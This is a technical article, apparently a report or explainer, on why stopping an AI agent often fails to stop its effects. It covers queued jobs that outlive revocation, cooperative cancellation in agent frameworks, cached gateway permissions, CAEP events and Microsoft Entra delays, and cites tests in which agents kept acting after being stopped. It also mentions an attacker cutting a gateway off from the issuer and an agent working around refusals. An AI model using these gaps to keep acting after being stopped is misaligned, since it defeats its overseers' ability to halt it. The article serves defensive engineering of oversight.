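| The agent's refresh token | Order goes through | Order fails, if the issuer checks the account at each exchange |
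| The worker's own service key | Order goes through | Order goes through |
| The worker's own key, after asking the issuer whether the agent's grant is still valid | Order goes through | Worker drops the job |

As the top row shows, a 60-minute token expires during a four-hour wait, which is why companies give workers their own credentials. Putting the refresh token in the message solves that problem but leaves a long-lived secret in every queued job, so many systems end up using the service key.

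When a worker places an order with a service key, the order system checks the worker's permission, which is still valid after the agent is stopped. A check this late therefore helps only if the job includes the agent's name and the grant the agent acted under, and something compares both with current records before the order goes out.

Even then a small gap remains. If the worker checks with the issuer at 14:00:00 and submits the order at 14:00:20, a stop at 14:00:10 comes too late, so the worker should check immediately before it submits. Operations with two steps are harder to stop. Zhu and Wang point out that a token may authorise a preparatory step and then not be checked again at the final step. For example, the agent might reserve forty pallets at 09:58, and the supplier's system might automatically turn the reservation into a sale at 17:00, regardless of any check the company makes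 at 14:00.

Zhu and Wang also tested this situation in a suite with simulated services. An already scheduled effect went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a run that retired the authority centrally but had no check at the point of effect. Both runs that added such a check blocked it. The suite has only 17 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real systems behave this way.

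### How long a queue holds a job

Amazon SQS, AWS's message queue service, keeps a message for four days by default, and customers can set that period to anything from 60 seconds to 14 days, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS message quotas*. If a company using the default shuts down all its worker programs on Monday and restarts them on Thursday, they will run the jobs still queued from Monday.

SQS can delay a message by at most 15 minutes, so a job due four hours later has to wait somewhere else, usually in a scheduler that puts it on the queue at the right time. An administrator who empties the queue at 10:00 would not remove the bulk order, because it isn't there yet.

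When a worker receives a message, SQS hides the message from other workers but keeps it. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains that the message reappears unless the worker deletes it in time, which is 30 seconds by default and can be up to 12 hours. This protects jobs against crashes. Unfortunately, killing a worker to stop an agent looks the same to the queue as a crash:

1. At 14:00:00 worker A picks up the bulk order, and SQS hides the message.
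2. At 14:00:01 an administrator kills worker A, before it has submitted anything.
3. At 14:00:30 the message reappears.
4. Worker B picks it up and places the order.

With a 12-hour timeout, the message would reappear at two in the morning, when the people who handled the incident are asleep. To stop the job, the administrator has to kill the worker and delete the message.

Even a deleted message can reappear. SQS stores copies of each message on several servers, and AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* warns that if a server is unavailable during the deletion, its copy may be delivered later. AWS describes this as rare and advises customers to make processing idempotent, so that running a job twice has no more effect than running it once. The usual method is to give each order a unique number and have the supplier refuse any number it has already received.

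Refusing repeated order numbers works well against duplicates, but not against a deleted order that comes back. If the administrator deleted the bulk order before any worker ran it, the supplier has never received that order number and has no reason to refuse the returning copy.

Jobs that keep failing can last longest. Companies often have SQS move them to a dead-letter queue for an engineer to review later. A message in a standard queue keeps its original age after the move, but in a FIFO queue, which delivers messages in order, the retention period restarts, according to AWS's *Setting-up dead-letter queue retention in Amazon SQS*. If both FIFO queues keep messages for 14 days, a message could last for nearly 28. An engineer who then resubmits the whole backlog may run jobs for an agent that the company stopped weeks earlier.

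### Revoking a task in Celery

Celery, a widely used task queue for Python programs, has a command that lets an administrator revoke a queued task by its identifier. Celery broadcasts the identifier to all running workers, and each worker adds it to a list and skips the task when its turn comes.

The command does not stop a task that has already started. According to Celery's *Workers Guide*, an administrator can add a "terminate" option, but this kills the process running the task, which may have started a different task by the time the signal arrives. The guide calls the option a last resort and tells developers never to use it from a program. It isn't available for workers that run their tasks on threads.

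A waiting task stays revoked only while the workers have it on their lists of revoked tasks. Workers keep these lists in memory and copy them from each other when they start, so if all the workers restart together, the lists are lost and the revoked tasks can run. An administrator can prevent this by having each worker save its list to a file. One user reported on GitHub that a revocation sent while the worker was offline was lost, and that the task ran when the worker came back. Saving the list to a file hadn't helped. This is a single report, but it is consistent with the guide's description of the broadcast.

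In an incident, revoking suspicious tasks is therefore most likely to fail when someone does it after shutting down the workers and before restarting them.

A worker's list also has a default size limit of 50,000 identifiers. Once the list exceeds this limit, Celery lets revocations expire after three hours. If a clean-up at 10:00 revoked 60,000 tasks, the entry for the bulk order could expire at 13:00, an hour before the job is due.

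Since version 5.6, Celery marks a task as revoked as soon as someone sends the revoke command. Previously, the status changed only when a worker skipped the task, which could leave it listed as pending forever. The revoked status is now weaker evidence that a task was stopped, because it appears before any worker has skipped the task.

Celery supports revocation only when it uses RabbitMQ or Redis to pass messages, so a company that runs Celery on SQS can't revoke tasks.

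### Suspended schedules in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across many machines and uses CronJobs to schedule recurring work. At each scheduled time, a CronJob creates a Job, which starts one or more Pods containing the running program. If the purchasing agent checks stock levels every hour, a CronJob may well start it each time.

Suspending the CronJob prevents further runs from starting. As Kubernetes' *CronJob* makes clear, it does not affect Jobs that have already begun. Editing the CronJob, for instance to take out a credential, likewise changes only later runs. The other controls have their own limits:

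| Action | Later scheduled runs | The run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the CronJob | Wait until someone lifts the suspension | Continues |
| Suspend the Job | Start as usual | Its Pods end until someone resumes the Job |
| Delete the Job | Start as usual | Its Pods end |
| Delete the Pod | Start as usual | Kubernetes starts a new Pod |

The last row surprises people because the Pod is what they can see running. Kubernetes' *Jobs* describes replacing the Pod as normal behaviour, since a Job's purpose is to finish the work. Suspending the Job is the better choice, but it isn't instant, because the program is sent a termination signal and then allowed a grace period to finish (Kubernetes, 2021).

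A Job also retries after failures, by default up to six times. It waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to a maximum of six minutes, so the six waits add up to ten and a half minutes. If the administrator has revoked the agent's token and the order system now refuses it, every attempt fails. These failures are harmless if the program does nothing before the refused step, but if it emails the supplier before placing the order, the supplier could get seven emails after the agent was meant to have stopped.

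Lifting a suspension can also start work. Kubernetes treats runs that fell within the suspension as missed and schedules them immediately once it is lifted, unless the CronJob has a deadline for late starts. An administrator who suspended the stock check on Monday should set a short deadline before switching it back on, or the agent will start by catching up on the missed runs.

### Asking another system to cancel

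An administrator can inspect the company's own queues, but if an agent has started work on someone else's server, the company can usually only request cancellation.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), long-running work of this kind is called a task. The protocol's *Tasks* feature lets a server answer a tool call with a handle instead of a result. The agent's software uses the handle to check the task's status, supply further input or request cancellation. The feature was experimental in the November 2025 version of the protocol and became a separate extension alongside the July 2026 version. The Agentic AI Foundation gives database migrations and multi-step agent workflows as examples of suitable work, and both can do a lot of damage if they continue after a stop.

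The Model Context Protocol overview describes cancellation as cooperative. The server acknowledges the request with an empty reply but does not have to stop the task. The protocol's instructions for implementers add that the task may still end in another state, such as "completed".

An acknowledgement therefore shows only that the server received the request. To find out what happened, the client has to keep checking the status until the task ends. If the final status is "completed", the effect has probably happened. "Cancelled" is more reassuring, but it describes only the server's own task, and the server may have added work to another queue before cancelling it.

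The agent's software normally holds the handles needed to cancel its tasks, and an administrator who kills the agent before cancelling its tasks may lose them. The server must store a task before it replies, so the task doesn't depend on the client and can keep running when nobody is left who knows how to cancel it. Companies should record the handles outside the agent's process.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, takes the same approach. According to Zhu and Wang, it specifies an attempt to cancel but does not guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. They consider this necessary because remote work may already have passed the point where it can be recalled. Many servers therefore couldn't meet a stronger guarantee.

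### What six frameworks did after a cancellation

The agent's own framework runs in the company's process and has a function called "cancel". Khan's tests without a language model covered that function, along with timeouts and resumption. Each test program contained one tool that wrote to a log at the moment its action became irreversible. Before running anything, Khan wrote down what would count as a violation. Cancellation counted as violated if the caller had been told the run was cancelled and the effect appeared in the log afterwards.

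| Framework | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout | Completed effect repeated on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No | No |
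| CrewAI | Yes | Yes, but the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards | No result |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In every framework, at least one ordinary way of running a tool allowed an effect to occur after the cancellation. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments, so these effects were not accidents of timing.

Khan made the programs as small as possible and says explicitly that they can show that a failure exists but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. The results apply to particular releases from mid-2026, and any of the frameworks may have changed since.

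Khan also found that in all five frameworks that can pause for human approval before an action takes place, the pause did not reliably stop the run's other actions.

### Why a blocked thread carries on

The pattern in the cancellation column has a fairly simple cause. Much agent software is asynchronous, meaning that a function that has to wait hands control back to the framework at a marked point and continues later. The framework can deliver a cancellation at that point, and this worked in Khan's tests of purely asynchronous tools in the three Python frameworks for which there is a result.

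Many tools aren't written that way. They make an ordinary call to the supplier and do nothing until the answer arrives. To keep such a call from freezing everything else, the framework runs it on a separate thread. A cancellation then goes like this:

1. The thread sends the order and waits inside the network call.
2. The operator cancels the run.
3. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is cancelled.
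4. The supplier accepts the order and replies.
5. The thread wakes up and continues with its next line of code.

While it waits, the thread runs no code that could notice the cancellation. Python has no safe way to end the thread from outside, because it may hold a lock that other threads would then wait for forever, or it may have changed only one of two records that have to agree. The operating system can end the whole process, but that also ends every other run in it. Celery's "terminate" option presumably excludes thread-based workers for the same reason.

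JavaScript can't interrupt an asynchronous operation once it has begun, so even a purely asynchronous tool in LangGraph.js took effect after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation.

An operator has no practical way to see any of this. The same order tool may stop properly in one deployment but not in another because their developers chose different network libraries.

Khan ranks these failures below the approval failure, reasoning that they usually involve a single action already in progress. That is reasonable for a tool that makes one call, but a tool working through a list of 200 orders on a worker thread will still place all 200 unless its code checks for cancellation between orders.

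### Timeouts and repeated steps

A timeout is an automatic stop, and the frameworks handle timeouts differently. Two of the Python frameworks, LangGraph and Microsoft's, had no built-in timeout for a run in the tested releases, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. When the deadline passed, the program reported a timeout, but the tool's action still took effect. CrewAI made the caller wait until the late tool had finished, and only then reported the timeout.

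The OpenAI framework is the most transparent about this limitation. It doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, and a developer who tries to set one gets an error while building the program. This is less convenient, but it prevents anyone from relying on a timeout that doesn't work.

A false timeout also tends to prompt a retry, which can duplicate the work. If the purchasing agent's software gets a timeout error for an order that is still going through, it may submit a second one.

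Resuming a run can also repeat an action. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that placed an order before pausing will place it again when resumed. LangGraph documents this behavior. The other three frameworks with a result record what they have finished and continue from there.

In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, the paused step restarted every time, but completed effects in other steps ran only once. A developer can therefore avoid most repeated actions by giving each irreversible action its own step.

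The effects of a crash are less predictable. Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that a crash while the software is saving its progress could make a finished step run again on one machine but not on another, because two of the writes had no fixed order. Several other developers reproduced the repeated step.

### Temporal as a comparison

The obvious response to these results is to use software designed for long-running work, such as Temporal. It records each completed step in a permanent history, which it uses to rebuild the state of the job after a failure. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal with automatic retries switched off, so that a retry couldn't be mistaken for a failure of the stop.

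After a forced restart, Temporal used the recorded result of a step that had already finished instead of running it again, as designed. It is therefore clearly better than LangGraph at avoiding repeated effects.

Whether cancellation stopped a running step depended on how the tool was written. In Temporal, a running step can send periodic progress reports, called heartbeats, and the server delivers any cancellation in its response. (These are unrelated to the signed heartbeats in Deochake's design.) A step that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further. An otherwise identical step that sent none still took effect after the caller had been told the work was cancelled. Timeouts failed in the same way, and Temporal's log recorded the completion of a step that had already timed out.

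Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so it isn't a defect. An administrator who adopts such a system no longer has to deal with repeated work, but still depends on whoever writes each tool to make it stop. The system lets them do this by having the tool report regularly and act on the response. A tool that reports every ten seconds can stop within about ten seconds.

### Reports from users

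Khan searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers to see whether these failures also occur outside tests, and found 13 reports by other people that directly described one of the failures. The reports date from March 2025 to May 2026. Six concerned repeated effects, five concerned approvals and two concerned cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow ignored a cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex function ran to the end after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

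The LlamaIndex report doesn't quite match the table above, where the timeout test found no problem. The user may have had a different version or run the function in a different way, and small tests cover only the cases that their writers thought of.

We can't calculate a failure rate from thirteen reports, because nobody knows how many runs people cancelled without trouble in the same period. Most of the reports come from the framework with the largest public tracker, which may just have the most users. Some failures may also go unreported, because a person who cancels a run and sees "cancelled" has little reason to check whether the order was placed. The reports establish little beyond the fact that these failures happen to real users.

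### Is cooperative cancellation a fault?

Developers of these systems deliberately made cancellation cooperative, and they had a good reason. Stopping a program at an arbitrary moment can leave data half-changed. For example, if the purchasing agent pays for an order but is stopped before it records the payment, somebody may pay again.

Celery's guide warns that a forced shutdown can interrupt a Python program at any point, including while it saves to a database. With one popular database library, the program then can't determine whether the save failed or succeeded and was interrupted during cleanup. If the queue also redelivers unfinished jobs, the forced shutdown could create an extra order that waiting for the job to finish would have avoided.

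The developers are right about the step in progress, because it is usually better to let a payment finish and be recorded than to cut it off. But a framework should not report that a run is cancelled while one of its tools is still working. It could report "cancelling" until the last thread has ended, so that the operator would know to wait. MCP's separate final status makes this possible for clients that read it.

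The argument does not extend to the next step either. A worker can check for a stop between paying one invoice and the next, and stopping there puts no data at risk. The same is true of jobs still waiting in a queue. Most of the work described in this section could have stopped cleanly if something had checked for a stop before the next step or job began.

Waiting for running tasks to finish also needs a time limit. Celery has an optional "soft shutdown" that gives running tasks a set number of seconds to finish and then ends them, and the Kubernetes grace period works similarly. The right limit depends on how much harm a task could do in that time compared with the harm of cutting it off. Thirty seconds is plenty of time for an email tool to finish but may be too short for a database migration.

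A request to stop has no effect, however, if an attacker has taken over the agent or the tool is stuck in a loop that never checks for the request. The company then needs a control outside the agent's software that can refuse the action when it arrives, such as the order system itself or the external gate that Khan proposes.

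## Getting a revocation to every place that enforces it

The order system can refuse the bulk order at 14:00 only if it has current information about the agent. If the company has one order system, a single lookup is enough. If it has dozens of gateways, some run by suppliers, the administrator's decision has to reach every one, and each gateway keeps allowing the agent's requests until the decision arrives.

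### Why gateways reuse old answers

A gateway may need the purchasing agent's roles and group memberships, the company's policies and the state of the account to decide whether the agent can create an order. Most gateways cache this information, meaning they fetch it once and reuse it for a while.

One reason is speed. Microsoft's Entra ID, for example, doesn't offer introspection, the per-request query to the issuer. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, Microsoft says an extra trip to the issuer for every API call doesn't scale and costs too much.

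The other reason is availability. Suppose the order system and the issuer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the order system has to check every request with the issuer, it is unusable for about 17.5 hours a year. With cached answers, it can keep working through most of the issuer's failures, which reduces the downtime to about nine hours.

### Polling, pushed events and expiry

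A gateway can poll the issuer for changes at regular intervals, the issuer can push a message to the gateway when something changes, or the gateway's stored answer can expire, forcing it to fetch a new one. Suppose the company has three gateways, each using a different method, and the administrator stops the agent at 10:00:00.

- Gateway A polls every 60 seconds. It last asked at 09:59:50, so it finds the revocation at 10:00:50.
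- Gateway B relies on pushed events. The issuer sends one at 10:00:01, but B is restarting. The issuer tries again 30 seconds later, and B applies the change at 10:00:32.
- Gateway C keeps each answer for ten minutes. It stored the last one at 09:58:00, so it asks again at 10:08:00.

| Gateway | Delay in this example | Longest delay | Calls the agent can make, at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
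| A, polling | 50 seconds | 60 seconds, plus the time a poll takes | 25 |
| B, push | 32 seconds | Unlimited, if the issuer stops retrying | 16 |
| C, expiry | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 240 |

If the agent can use any of the three gateways, it keeps its access for eight minutes, and faster polling at gateway A makes no difference. But delays on the same path add up. If gateway A polls a regional server that polls the issuer every five minutes, the longest delay at gateway A is about six minutes.

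The methods also fail differently. Gateway A gets an error when a poll fails and can raise an alarm. When an event goes missing, Gateway B receives nothing, just as it would on a day without revocations. Gateway C ends the old permission without needing a message. A company that uses polling or push should therefore also set an expiry on cached answers in case the messages fail.

A cached permission has to expire a fixed time after the issuer last confirmed it. Some caches restart that period whenever a program uses the entry, so an agent that calls every two seconds would keep its old permission indefinitely.

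### What a Shared Signals event contains

Pushed events are easy to arrange inside one company's software but harder between companies, which have to agree on a format. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is a standard for sending events between companies. It calls the system that sends events the transmitter and the system that gets them the receiver, and one system can be both. For example, an identity server might send a supplier notice that it has ended a session, and receive a warning from the supplier about suspicious orders.

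The two sides first set up a stream and agree on which types of event it carries, which users or agents it covers and how it delivers events (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). They can also verify that the stream works, which helps with missing events.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves. The version by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, has eight types, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in risk level. Each event is a signed token in the same format as a self-contained access token. For the purchasing agent it might contain:

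| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's identity server | Identifies who issued the event |
| `aud` | The supplier's ordering service | Identifies the intended receiver |
| `jti` | A unique string | Identifies this event |
| `iat` | 10:00:01 | Gives the time the issuer created the event |
| `sub_id` | The purchasing agent's session | Identifies what has changed |
| Event type | Session revoked | Describes the change |
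| `event_timestamp` (optional) | 10:00:00 | Gives the time of the revocation itself |
| `initiating_entity` (optional) | Admin | Shows that an administrator caused it |

A receiver can compare the two times to see how long the sender took to react. They are 168 seconds apart in the specification's sample event. The sample is invented, but it shows that even a promptly delivered event may describe something that happened minutes earlier.

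Cappalli and Tulshibagwale intend the events for "human or robotic" users, so an agent can be the subject of one, but none of the eight types specifically covers withdrawing a delegation from one agent to another. A company that uses CAEP for this has to map the withdrawal onto one of those types, for instance by treating each delegation as a session.

### What an acknowledgement proves

With push delivery, the transmitter sends the event to the receiver's web address. The receiver checks that the event is authentic and intended for it, and that it accepts events from this transmitter. It then stores the event and replies with the code 202, "Accepted". *RFC 8935*, the standard for push delivery, advises the receiver to reply immediately after storing the event and do any further processing later. A receiver that follows this advice acknowledges the event before it has changed anyone's access.

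The standard also states that events "are not commands", and a receiver may ignore any that aren't relevant to it. Once a receiver acknowledges an event, it isn't guaranteed to get that event again. If no acknowledgement arrives, the implementer decides whether to retry, assume the event arrived or set it aside for a person to examine.

*RFC 8936*, a companion standard by Backman, Jones and colleagues, covers polling. The receiver can ask for events at intervals, or make a request that stays open until an event is ready, which is nearly as fast as push. Here too, the receiver should acknowledge an event before acting on it, where possible. The transmitter may discard events that go uncollected for too long, so a receiver that comes back after a long failure may not get every revocation it missed.

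An acknowledgement under either standard therefore proves that the receiver got a valid event, not that any gateway has started refusing the agent.

### How widely companies use these standards

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions of SSF and CAEP in September 2025, together with a third specification for changes to accounts. It named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted them.

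The following month's interoperability test covered eight implementations, two of them from SGNL, where Tulshibagwale works. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that five passed with push delivery only. The published results show that the products could exchange events, but they include no timings.

Products vary in maturity. The identity software company SailPoint has a transmitter that sends session-revoked events when, for example, a person's status changes, according to its *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*. Google began a closed beta of a receiver in September 2025, according to Google Workspace's *Available in closed beta* (2025), and still labelled the receiver a beta in its integration guide in April 2026.

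Another profile meant to make CAEP products work together more reliably is unfinished. The working group agreed on 15 September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The review and vote take about three months, so the profile can't become final before mid-December.

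Instead of sending an issuer an event that it may ignore, a system could send a request that the issuer should act on. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes such a request, which would revoke all of a user's tokens at once and require a new login. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft that expired at the end of August 2026. Even if it became a standard, it would address only the first part of the problem, because the issuer would still have to tell the gateways about the revocation.

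### Delays in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's version of CAEP, called continuous access evaluation or CAE, has been generally available since January 2022. When an administrator disables a user's account or revokes the user's refresh tokens, Entra sends an event to services such as Exchange (email) and SharePoint (documents). Those services then reject the user's access token even if it hasn't expired.

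Microsoft describes the response as near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay for four services, using eight kinds of event with three runs each. It sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

| Change | Microsoft's stated delay | ERNW's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Account or credential event, SharePoint and Teams | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
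| Same, Exchange | Up to 15 minutes | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Same, Microsoft Graph (the shared API for Microsoft's services) | Up to 15 minutes | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Move to a forbidden network address | Instant | 0 seconds in every run |
| Change of group membership or access policy | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy changes | Not measured |

ERNW rightly treats its figures as rough indications, but they suggest that Microsoft's 15-minute limit is cautious and that an organisation can't predict the delay for a particular request very precisely.

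The network address check may give an instant result because it doesn't depend on a new event. The service already has a copy of the location policy, and each request arrives with its network address. This is a simpler explanation than ERNW's, which takes the instant result as evidence that the event channel is sound. Disabling an account does require a new event, because only the issuer has the account's new status and must send it to the service.

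An administrator who tries to stop an agent by removing it from the "purchasing" group might not expect the long delay before group changes take effect. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises also revoking the user's sessions, which does trigger an event.

Undoing a mistaken stop can take longer than the stop did. Microsoft says SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange 35 to 40 minutes.

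AWS describes permission changes as eventually consistent, meaning that they reach every server, but at different times. Until a change has reached them all, one server may reject a request that another still allows. The policy AWS uses to deny a role's older sessions spreads the same way, so one rejected request doesn't show that the agent has lost access everywhere.

### How much of Entra the events cover

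ERNW obtained tokens for 740 Microsoft services that it could inspect and found that only 33 (about 4.5%) supported CAE. Azure Resource Manager, which creates and deletes cloud resources, and Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, showed no sign of support. An agent with access to either could do more harm than one that reads email.

Even when a service supports CAE, the program requesting a token chooses whether to ask for one that responds to events. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications ask for ordinary tokens when using services that support CAE. Outside companies have no public way to connect their own services directly to CAE. CAE also excludes guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors.

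Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), a commentary on ERNW's findings, calls the picture "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's description. It reports that a month of logs from a small test organisation showed sign-ins with CAE tokens for only three applications. Microsoft has extended coverage to Azure DevOps and, most recently, to Power Platform in August 2026.

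Many agents run under service principals, which are Entra's accounts for programs. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a disabled service principal can lose access to Microsoft Graph within minutes, rather than after 60 to 90 minutes. The program has to request this capability, so a company that wants to stop an agent quickly should check whether the agent's program requests it.

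### Long-lived tokens and missing events

Microsoft lets CAE tokens last for up to 28 hours because it relies on events to end access early. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

A long-lived token is dangerous at a service that accepts it but doesn't receive revocation events. Suppose two services accept 28-hour tokens, and only the first receives events. The purchasing agent got its tokens at 09:50, and the administrator disables its account at 10:00. The first service receives the event and starts refusing the agent at 10:05. The second accepts the token until it expires at 13:50 the next day. If the agent calls each service every two seconds, it makes about 150 calls to the first and 50,000 to the second after its account is disabled.

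Entra largely avoids this combination because it gives a program that can't handle CAE an ordinary token, which lasts one hour by default. Only seven of the 33 supporting services in ERNW's sample issued the longer tokens. A company that copies the long lifetime for its own agents needs the same safeguard, and should issue long tokens for a service only after confirming that the service receives and acts on the events.

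Commentators disagree about whether the longer-lived tokens are safer even where events work. Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that they are safer because a critical event can end one at any moment, while an ordinary token stays valid until it needs renewal. ERNW replies that this holds only if the events cover everything that matters. A thief using a stolen token may not trigger any event and could keep access for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes.

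The long-lived token with events is better when an administrator deliberately disables an account, because the disabling is itself an event. When nobody has noticed a theft, only a shorter lifetime limits use of the stolen token. Companies can combine the two by setting any sign-in frequency in their access policy. ERNW found that this returns CAE tokens to the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes while leaving the events in place.

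### Six stages from decision to prevented effect

An administrator who sends an event still needs to determine when the revocation is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The transmitter has stored a signed event for delivery |
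| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5, prevented | No effect has passed through any gateway during a set period after the revocation |

For a grant *e*, a set of gateways *G*(*e*) and an observation period *W*, they define completion as:

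Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

The formula omits C1 to C3 because they record only progress towards the gateways. The result covers only the listed gateways and requests during the chosen period, so it can't rule out an effect through an unlisted gateway.

Liu and colleagues prove that a system can't establish completion from evidence that ends at C3. Their proof can be illustrated with two cases in which the issuer, transmitter and receiver behave identically. In the first, the receiver informs all its gateways, and they refuse every request. In the second, one message from the receiver to a gateway gets lost, and that gateway allows a payment. The records up to C3 are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those records must give the same result for both. It will either wrongly report completion in the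 second case or fail to confirm it in the first. To tell the cases apart, the company needs evidence from the gateways or the affected systems, or a guarantee about what a gateway does when messages fail.

### The test on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues then built such a case on 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran the identity server Keycloak, its database, two receivers called A and B, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the requests and a controller that created the fault. A and B each had to notify four of the gateways.

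Each run had 30 blocks, and each block had three phases:

1. In the normal phase, Keycloak ended a session and sent a signed CAEP event to both receivers. Each receiver informed its gateways, and the test program sent 225 requests.
2. In the fault phase, a network rule stopped receiver B from reaching its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the test program could still reach every gateway.
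3. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule, waited for the missing receipts and sent the requests again.

Half the blocks started with the fault phase instead of the normal one, but recovery always followed the fault. The requests represented actions that agents had taken in an earlier benchmark, but each only created a harmless file or database row. The researchers counted these files and rows separately instead of relying on the gateways' reports. They then repeated the whole run on a second set of 16 machines.

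| Phase | Requests that took effect, in each run | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 6,750 | Acknowledged and stored the event, four gateway receipts |
| Fault | 3,360 of 6,750 | Acknowledged and stored the event, no gateway receipts |
| Recovery | 0 of 6,750 | Four gateway receipts |

In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 requests (49.78%) took effect even though receiver B had acknowledged the event. The test's design set this fraction in advance by assigning 112 requests to receiver B's gateways. If the fault had cut off one gateway instead of four, about an eighth of the requests would have taken effect. The 49.78% figure therefore measures the effect of this particular fault and doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in real systems.

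Unsurprisingly, the four gateways the researchers cut off kept working from old information. The more useful finding is that every record an administrator would normally check showed success. Keycloak correctly listed the event as delivered, and receiver B correctly listed it as stored.

In a smaller test on one machine, a different policy engine also let through 112 of 225 requests when the researchers blocked updates after they were stored. A defect in one piece of gateway software is therefore an unlikely explanation.

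In a test of whether polling could repair a missed push, a gateway polled for its own event, received it and began to refuse requests. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so the same receiver can't collect it again by polling. A repair therefore has to start from a missing gateway receipt or from a separate record that the gateways can read.

### What a live agent did after the revocation

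The first test replayed a fixed list of requests. In another test, Liu and colleagues used a working agent, based on the model gpt-4.1-mini, that chose each action after seeing the result of the last. The agent attempted ten tasks with files and databases, twice under each of three conditions. It kept its access in one condition, and in the other two the researchers revoked its session just after its first tool call.

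| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

After a working revocation, the agent made fewer than two more calls per run on average before giving up, compared with about 19 when the revocation didn't reach the gateways. Many calls only read data and some runs changed nothing, so the 145 effects came from 16 runs.

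Only four of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's check for task completion. A more capable agent might make fewer unnecessary calls or find more ways around a refusal, so the ratio between the two columns may differ.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Before simulating 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues set limits on cost and performance for ten ways to distribute revocations. They hoped to show that pushing revocations, with an independent repair path as backup, would meet all the limits even with heavy interference.

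When a fifth of the direct deliveries were blocked, gateways using push with repair wrongly allowed an average of 0.9 requests each, compared with 50.5 under polling every ten seconds. Push with repair needed eight messages per gateway, within the limit of 8.1, and polling needed six. When half the deliveries were blocked, push with repair still wrongly allowed only 1.7 requests per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, which exceeded the limit.

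The researchers were right to report this as a failure by their own standard. A company might well find the design worthwhile, because it avoids nearly 49 unauthorised requests with only three and a half extra messages per gateway. These designs were simulated, though, and real products may behave differently.

The second hypothesis was that a "risk-aware" schedule would reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything alike. In 204 recorded runs of benchmark tasks, it did slightly worse on both. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't justify the extra complexity.

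### Why no message can reach a gateway that is cut off

Better delivery can reduce these failures, but it can't help a gateway that has lost every connection to the issuer. The gateway receives the same information whether or not the administrator has stopped the agent, so it must treat the agent's next request the same way in both cases. A faster protocol, more retries or a stronger signature wouldn't change this, because they all depend on a message arriving.

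The company can decide in advance whether a gateway that loses contact keeps allowing requests on old permissions (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed). In the same simulation, a design in which gateways checked every request with the issuer and refused it on error lost a fifth of its legitimate work when a fifth of the gateways were cut off.

The case for continuing to allow requests is that outages are far more common than revocations. Suppose an issuer is down for nine hours a year, and the company stops an agent urgently twice a year. If the two are unrelated, a stop would fall within an outage about once in 500 years. Refusing every request during outages would halt the company's purchasing for nine hours each year.

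That estimate is too comfortable if an attacker is involved. Someone who has taken over an agent gains from cutting off the gateway, just as an attacker could block a browser's certificate check. An incident that makes the company stop its agents might also be what brought down the issuer. The answer should therefore depend on what the action could do:

| Action | Without contact with the issuer | Reason |
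|---|---|---|
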